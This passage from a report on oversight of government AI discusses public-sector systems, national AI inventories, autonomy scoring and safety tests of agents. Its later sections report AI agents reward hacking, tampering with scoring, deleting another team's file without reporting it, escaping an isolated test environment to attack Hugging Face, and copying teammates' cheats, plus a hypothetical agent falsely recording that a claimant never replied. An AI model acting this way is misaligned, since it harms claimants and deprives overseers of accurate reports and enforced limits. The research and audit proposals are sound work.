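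That pattern comes from only seven systems and could easily have other explanations. Eva put far less at stake for each traveller than the benefits systems did for each claimant, it ran for only three months, and its designers and the government wanted the same thing. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch model were all built to catch people who had received too much money, and agencies with that aim may be slow to look for errors in their own favour.

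The way these cases became known also distorts the comparison. Governments set up inquiries after something has gone wrong, and few people study systems that work well. Suppose a country runs 900 fixed systems, of which 2% fail badly, and 100 learning systems, of which 4% do. Its newspapers would report 18 scandals about fixed systems and four about learning systems, even though learning systems fail at twice the rate. Robodebt and MiDAS are therefore not evidence that fixed systems are as risky as learning ones. Other published findings are selective too. Eva's designers had a strong incentive to publish a good result, and Allegheny County's findings exist only because the county was unusually open about a fault. Levy and colleagues describe research on the effects of public-sector algorithms as still "nascent".

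Robodebt shows that a predictable system can still be unsafe, and the Polish case shows that a right to override does not ensure real review. Eva shows that a government can let a system learn and act without approving each decision, at least when the task is narrow and the system's predictions can be checked quickly. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a review of the kind of learning that Eva used, found few large-scale uses in practice and singled out Eva as an impressive exception. None of the seven systems is known to have combined continuous learning with final, high-stakes decisions about individuals, so field evidence is missing for the combination that worries lawmakers most.

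## Inventories of government AI and tests of AI agents

Seven cases cannot show how many government systems act alone or keep learning. Official inventories could provide that count if agencies recorded both properties, but few inventories have a field for them. Methods for measuring an agent's autonomy are still at an early stage.

### What the US inventory records

In 2020 the legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues published *Government by Algorithm*, a survey of 142 US federal agencies outside the military and intelligence services. They found that 64 of the agencies (45%) had planned, piloted or adopted machine learning, in 157 uses altogether. They rated the technique in only 12% of these uses as highly sophisticated, but even a very simple program can refuse a claim without an official's involvement.

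The latest federal inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). About half of them (1,818) were in operation or in a pilot, and the rest were still in development or already retired.

The total's growth rate is uncertain because sources give different counts for 2024. Global Government Forum gives 1,757 uses, which makes the increase 105%. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives roughly 2,133, which makes it 69%. NASA accounts for a good part of the rise. FedScoop reports that it listed 425 uses, an increase of about 2,260%, which implies about 18 the year before. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the overall growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA.

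The inventory does not show how many of the 3,611 uses are autonomous or self-learning. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field that an agency may have to complete, including the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its supplier, its training data and any demographic variables it uses. No field specifically records how much the system does without a person, who approves its output, or whether it changes after deployment. Agencies do choose a class of AI from a list, but a class such as machine learning doesn't show whether the model is locked or whether an official signs its decisions.

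For high-impact systems in full use, agencies complete nine more fields, covering testing, an impact assessment, likely effects, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, appeals, and consultation with users and the public. Seven of the nine are multiple choice, and a benefits office could truthfully give the same seven answers for a tool that ranks files and for an agent that refuses claims by itself. An auditor could use the inventory to check part of a rule that sets oversight by a system's stakes, but not a rule that sets it by autonomy.

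Some entries include more detail in their free-text descriptions, which Huang and colleagues used to sort four federal systems by autonomy. These descriptions can also be vague. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said it was extremely difficult to tell from the Justice Department's inventory who was overseeing or auditing the systems.

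Agencies don't have to list every AI system separately. They can report 20 common uses of commercial AI by certifying that they have them, although high-impact uses always need a separate entry. Most of the 20 are as harmless as transcribing meetings, but the list also includes booking travel, managing help-desk tickets and running security controls, which an agent could do without anyone approving each step. Certification is a sensible way to save paperwork if stakes determine oversight, but it could hide some of the government's most autonomous software. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory, so Maven need not be listed either.

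### Registers in Britain, the Netherlands and the EU

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with people. Each record has a section on human decisions and review but no separate field for whether the tool learns, although an agency might mention retraining when describing the tool's maintenance. Government departments have had to publish these records since 2024, but parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 in January 2025.

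The Dutch government's Algorithm Register has a field for human intervention, which agencies complete in their own words. An agency might write that an employee always takes the final decision, but readers couldn't tell from this how often employees change the system's output. Clerks in Polish job centres also had the final decision, and they changed 0.58% of profiles.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides for a database of high-risk systems. Providers will have to enter each system's purpose, its inputs and how it works, and in most areas attach the instructions for use. Those instructions must describe the oversight measures and any changes the provider planned in advance. An inspector could therefore find both in an individual system's instructions, but could not count how many systems in the database learn.

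| Register | Autonomy level | Human involvement | Learning after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory, 2025 | No field | No field | No field |
| British transparency records | No field | Free text | Only if mentioned under maintenance |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | No field | Free text | Only if mentioned in the technical description |
| EU database, planned | No field | In the attached instructions | Planned changes, in the attached instructions |

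The Dutch audit of 2021 is still the closest thing to a count of both properties. It found that 29 of 86 algorithms made automated decisions and that none was fully self-learning. The auditors got these figures by asking ministries directly. Any of the registers could collect similar figures by adding two yes-or-no fields, one for whether any output takes effect before an official approves it and one for whether the system can change between approved versions.

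### Agents inside government

Several governments have announced AI agents, mostly with little information about how well they work. In December 2025 the FDA said it was giving all its employees agents for tasks such as managing meetings, reviewing products and planning inspections. Using them was optional, and the agency said they had built-in guidelines, including human oversight. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to build an assistant for its GOV.UK website that would guide people through public services, starting with job seekers. Neither announcement gave error rates.

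Officials disagree about whether a person should approve what agents do. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports on a conference in Washington in October. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said the department no longer had the staff or contractors to keep a human in the loop. He wants agents to do the work and report back, with "minimal privileges, minimal role", but to run without a person only if the agency manages risk well, has analysed its networks, and has a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a gun to a child.

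This was one official's view, not department policy, but it describes a pressure that the scales of autonomy leave out. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something designers choose. At an agency with too few staff, an AI agent may become more autonomous because nobody is available to check its work, regardless of the stakes. Rojas's conditions would also do more to keep out attackers than to prevent bad decisions. A benefits agent with minimal permissions on a well-monitored network could still deny benefits to eligible people.

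The officials at the conference talked more about speed than accuracy. Gray Barrett of the State Department estimated that its chatbot saves staff about two hours a week on average. That figure would be more useful with a count of the mistakes staff found. Such a count matters even more for an agent that acts before anyone reads its work.

### Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

An agency that wants to know how autonomous its agent is could read the agent's code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Peter Cihon, Merlin Stein and colleagues examine the software that connects a language model to its tools and determines when it must consult a person. They don't run the agent, so the inspection is cheap and can't do any damage. They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for making agents, and rated each on five attributes:

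| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
| Impact: environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that shields the host computer | Internet and host computer |
| Oversight: sequence of steps | Fixed in advance | Flexible, with a limit | No limit |
| Oversight: human involvement | Consults the user after every step | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
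| Oversight: what people can see | Dashboards or explanations | Logs | No logs |

Most ratings come from particular settings in the code. For example, AutoGen's setting for human involvement can be "always", "terminate" or "never", which correspond to the three columns.

Three researchers rated ten applications and then agreed on the results. They gave GPT-Academic, an assistant for academic work, the highest autonomy rating for its actions, environment and sequence of steps, because it can run any code, has access to the host computer and has no limit on its steps. It got the lowest autonomy rating for human involvement, because it consults the user after every step, and a middle rating for what people can see. AutoTx got a middle rating on everything except human involvement, where it got the highest autonomy rating because it never consults anyone. Cihon and colleagues do not combine the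 five ratings, so neither application counts as more autonomous overall. Lawmakers who wanted a single scale of autonomy would have to choose their own weights.

The "always" setting can also be misleading. It normally makes an agent wait for a person, but if the developer has added an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay. In Baum and Laux's terms, the developer has then replaced a gate with a switch.

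Systems made of several agents are even harder to rate. In two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, Cihon and colleagues found that one agent consulted a person and others worked without consulting anyone. Under their own criteria, such a mixture should get a middle rating, but they gave Dream Team the highest autonomy rating for human involvement and GraphRAG the lowest.

Agreement among the three raters was 0.64 overall, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, which were hard to rate because developers often add their own tools. An inspector would have the same trouble working out what a benefits agent could do, which is probably what the inspector would most need to know.

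Code also shows only the limits that developers intended. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Someone who had inspected only the environment's settings might well have rated it as tightly constrained.

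The impact ratings have a further weakness for public bodies because they depend on an agent's technical reach. An agent that can only use preset tools gets a middle rating for actions, even if one of those tools stops a tenant's housing benefit. An agent that writes and runs code on invented claims would get a higher rating, even if it could harm nobody. Cihon and colleagues note that consequences depend on where people use an agent, but their five attributes don't include this. They also say that inspecting code misses adaptive behaviour and feedback loops, so an agency would need another way to find out whether its agent learns.

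### Metrics for agents

*Defining AI Agents*, a September 2026 compendium by Mia Lassiter and Brinnae Bent of Duke University, groups methods for testing agents under five headings: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. Learning and autonomy are therefore measured separately, as they would need to be in any inventory that recorded both. Lassiter and Bent compiled the methods because they found no standard repository of them. Some, such as a formula for how directly a robot reaches its destination, have little to do with office work.

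The Tool Dexterity Index measures tool use, which is closer to what a benefits agent does. It gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, −1 for misusing a tool and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. Suppose that over 100 opportunities, one benefits agent uses the best tool 80 times, misuses a tool 10 times and ignores a better one 10 times. Its score is (80 − 10 − 5)/100, or 0.65. Another agent uses the best tool 77 times, misuses a tool once and ignores a better one 22 times, and also scores 0.65. If "misuse" means paying the wrong person and "ignoring a better tool" means looking up an address the slow way, the office should much prefer the second agent.

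Metrics like this one measure an agent's ability, but the office still has to decide what to permit, and its staff have to understand that decision. Lassiter and Bent cite an experiment by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. A setting that returns control to an official is of little use if she doesn't realise she has control.

High scores can also be misleading because agents can raise them by exploiting flaws in a test, which researchers call reward hacking. Lassiter and Bent report that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard project's developers found that agents often do this and evaluators seldom detect it. Several groups now measure reward hacking.

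### The same tasks, very different agents

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. For reward hacking, the tracker covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

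OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Ranking models with similar scores is therefore risky, but the difference of 62 percentage points between Astra and Flash is too large to be due to chance.

If a benefits office gave both models the same tools and let both act alone, the two agents would be equally autonomous. A rule based only on autonomy would then require the same oversight for each, although the Gemini agent cheats almost 80 times as often on these tasks. Such a rule might even favour an arrangement that lets more cheating through. Suppose the test rates carried over to the office, and an official who had to approve every decision by the Gemini agent caught 90% of its cheating. The cheating the official missed would affect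 6.3% of cases, compared with 0.8% if GPT-6.2 Astra worked without approval. The official would have to catch nearly 99% of the Gemini agent's cheating to match the 0.8% rate. By comparison, experienced staff with full records in Allegheny County rejected 43% of mistaken "mandatory" labels.

The office would still need to check the better agent. If that agent cheated in 0.8% of cases, an audit of 100 random cases would find no cheating 45% of the time. The same audit would expose the other agent immediately. Auditors therefore need larger samples to be confident about a more reliable agent. A less reliable one needs tighter control or, more sensibly, replacement.

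A change of model can matter as much as a change in autonomy. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor in 4.1%. That update was an improvement, but an office that accepts every new version without testing could also get a worse one. According to Will, the National Nuclear Security Administration has reduced this risk by using only specific models and monitoring them continuously. Some governments prefer models they can host themselves, which usually means models with public weights. The four such models in the tracker cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, so these governments may get more control over updates but a less trustworthy agent.

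No single test score can show which model is safest. Google's newest models were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A benefits agent that reads claimants' documents would need to do well in these tests as well as others.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tests don't vary autonomy, so they can't show whether it affects the results. Either model might cheat less, or cheat in ways that are harder to see, if a person had to approve each step.

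### How cheating spreads between agents

An agent's surroundings can change how often it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, including agents that rarely cheated when working alone.

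After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt to cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Among agents given a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Cheating could spread among AI agents in a benefits office if they shared case notes. Suppose one agent meets its deadline by recording that a claimant never replied, although her letter is in the file. An official notices and overrides the refusal, but the other agents can still read and imitate the note. The office would also have to delete it and search for similar ones. The spread of cheating would not change the agents' autonomy or a score based on their code.

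### What the tests leave out

An agent can treat claimants unfairly without cheating. Robodebt applied its formula exactly as officials intended, so a test for reward hacking would have found nothing. Cheating rates also do not measure whether an agent gives adequate reasons, treats similar claimants alike or recognises hardship.

Most test tasks also have a score or a stated rule, which makes cheating easier to define. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. In a benefits office, the nearest thing to a score may be a target such as closing 95% of claims within ten days. An agent could meet that target, possibly without breaking any rule, by asking for documents that claimants are unlikely to have and then rejecting the claims of those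 who don't reply.

Evaluators also miss some cheating. The institute uses a language model to search records of what agents did, and treats its results as minimum figures because the model may overlook cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable. Efroni therefore builds known shortcuts into the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one.

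A benefits office could run a similar test with old claims. It could prepare 200 files in which the claimant's reply is filed under the wrong heading, so that an agent could finish sooner by recording that the claimant never replied. Software would count how often the agent did this. The office could test two models, each with and without an official who approves refusals, and compare the four results to see whether the choice of model or the approval step prevented more wrongful refusals. It could repeat the test after every update.
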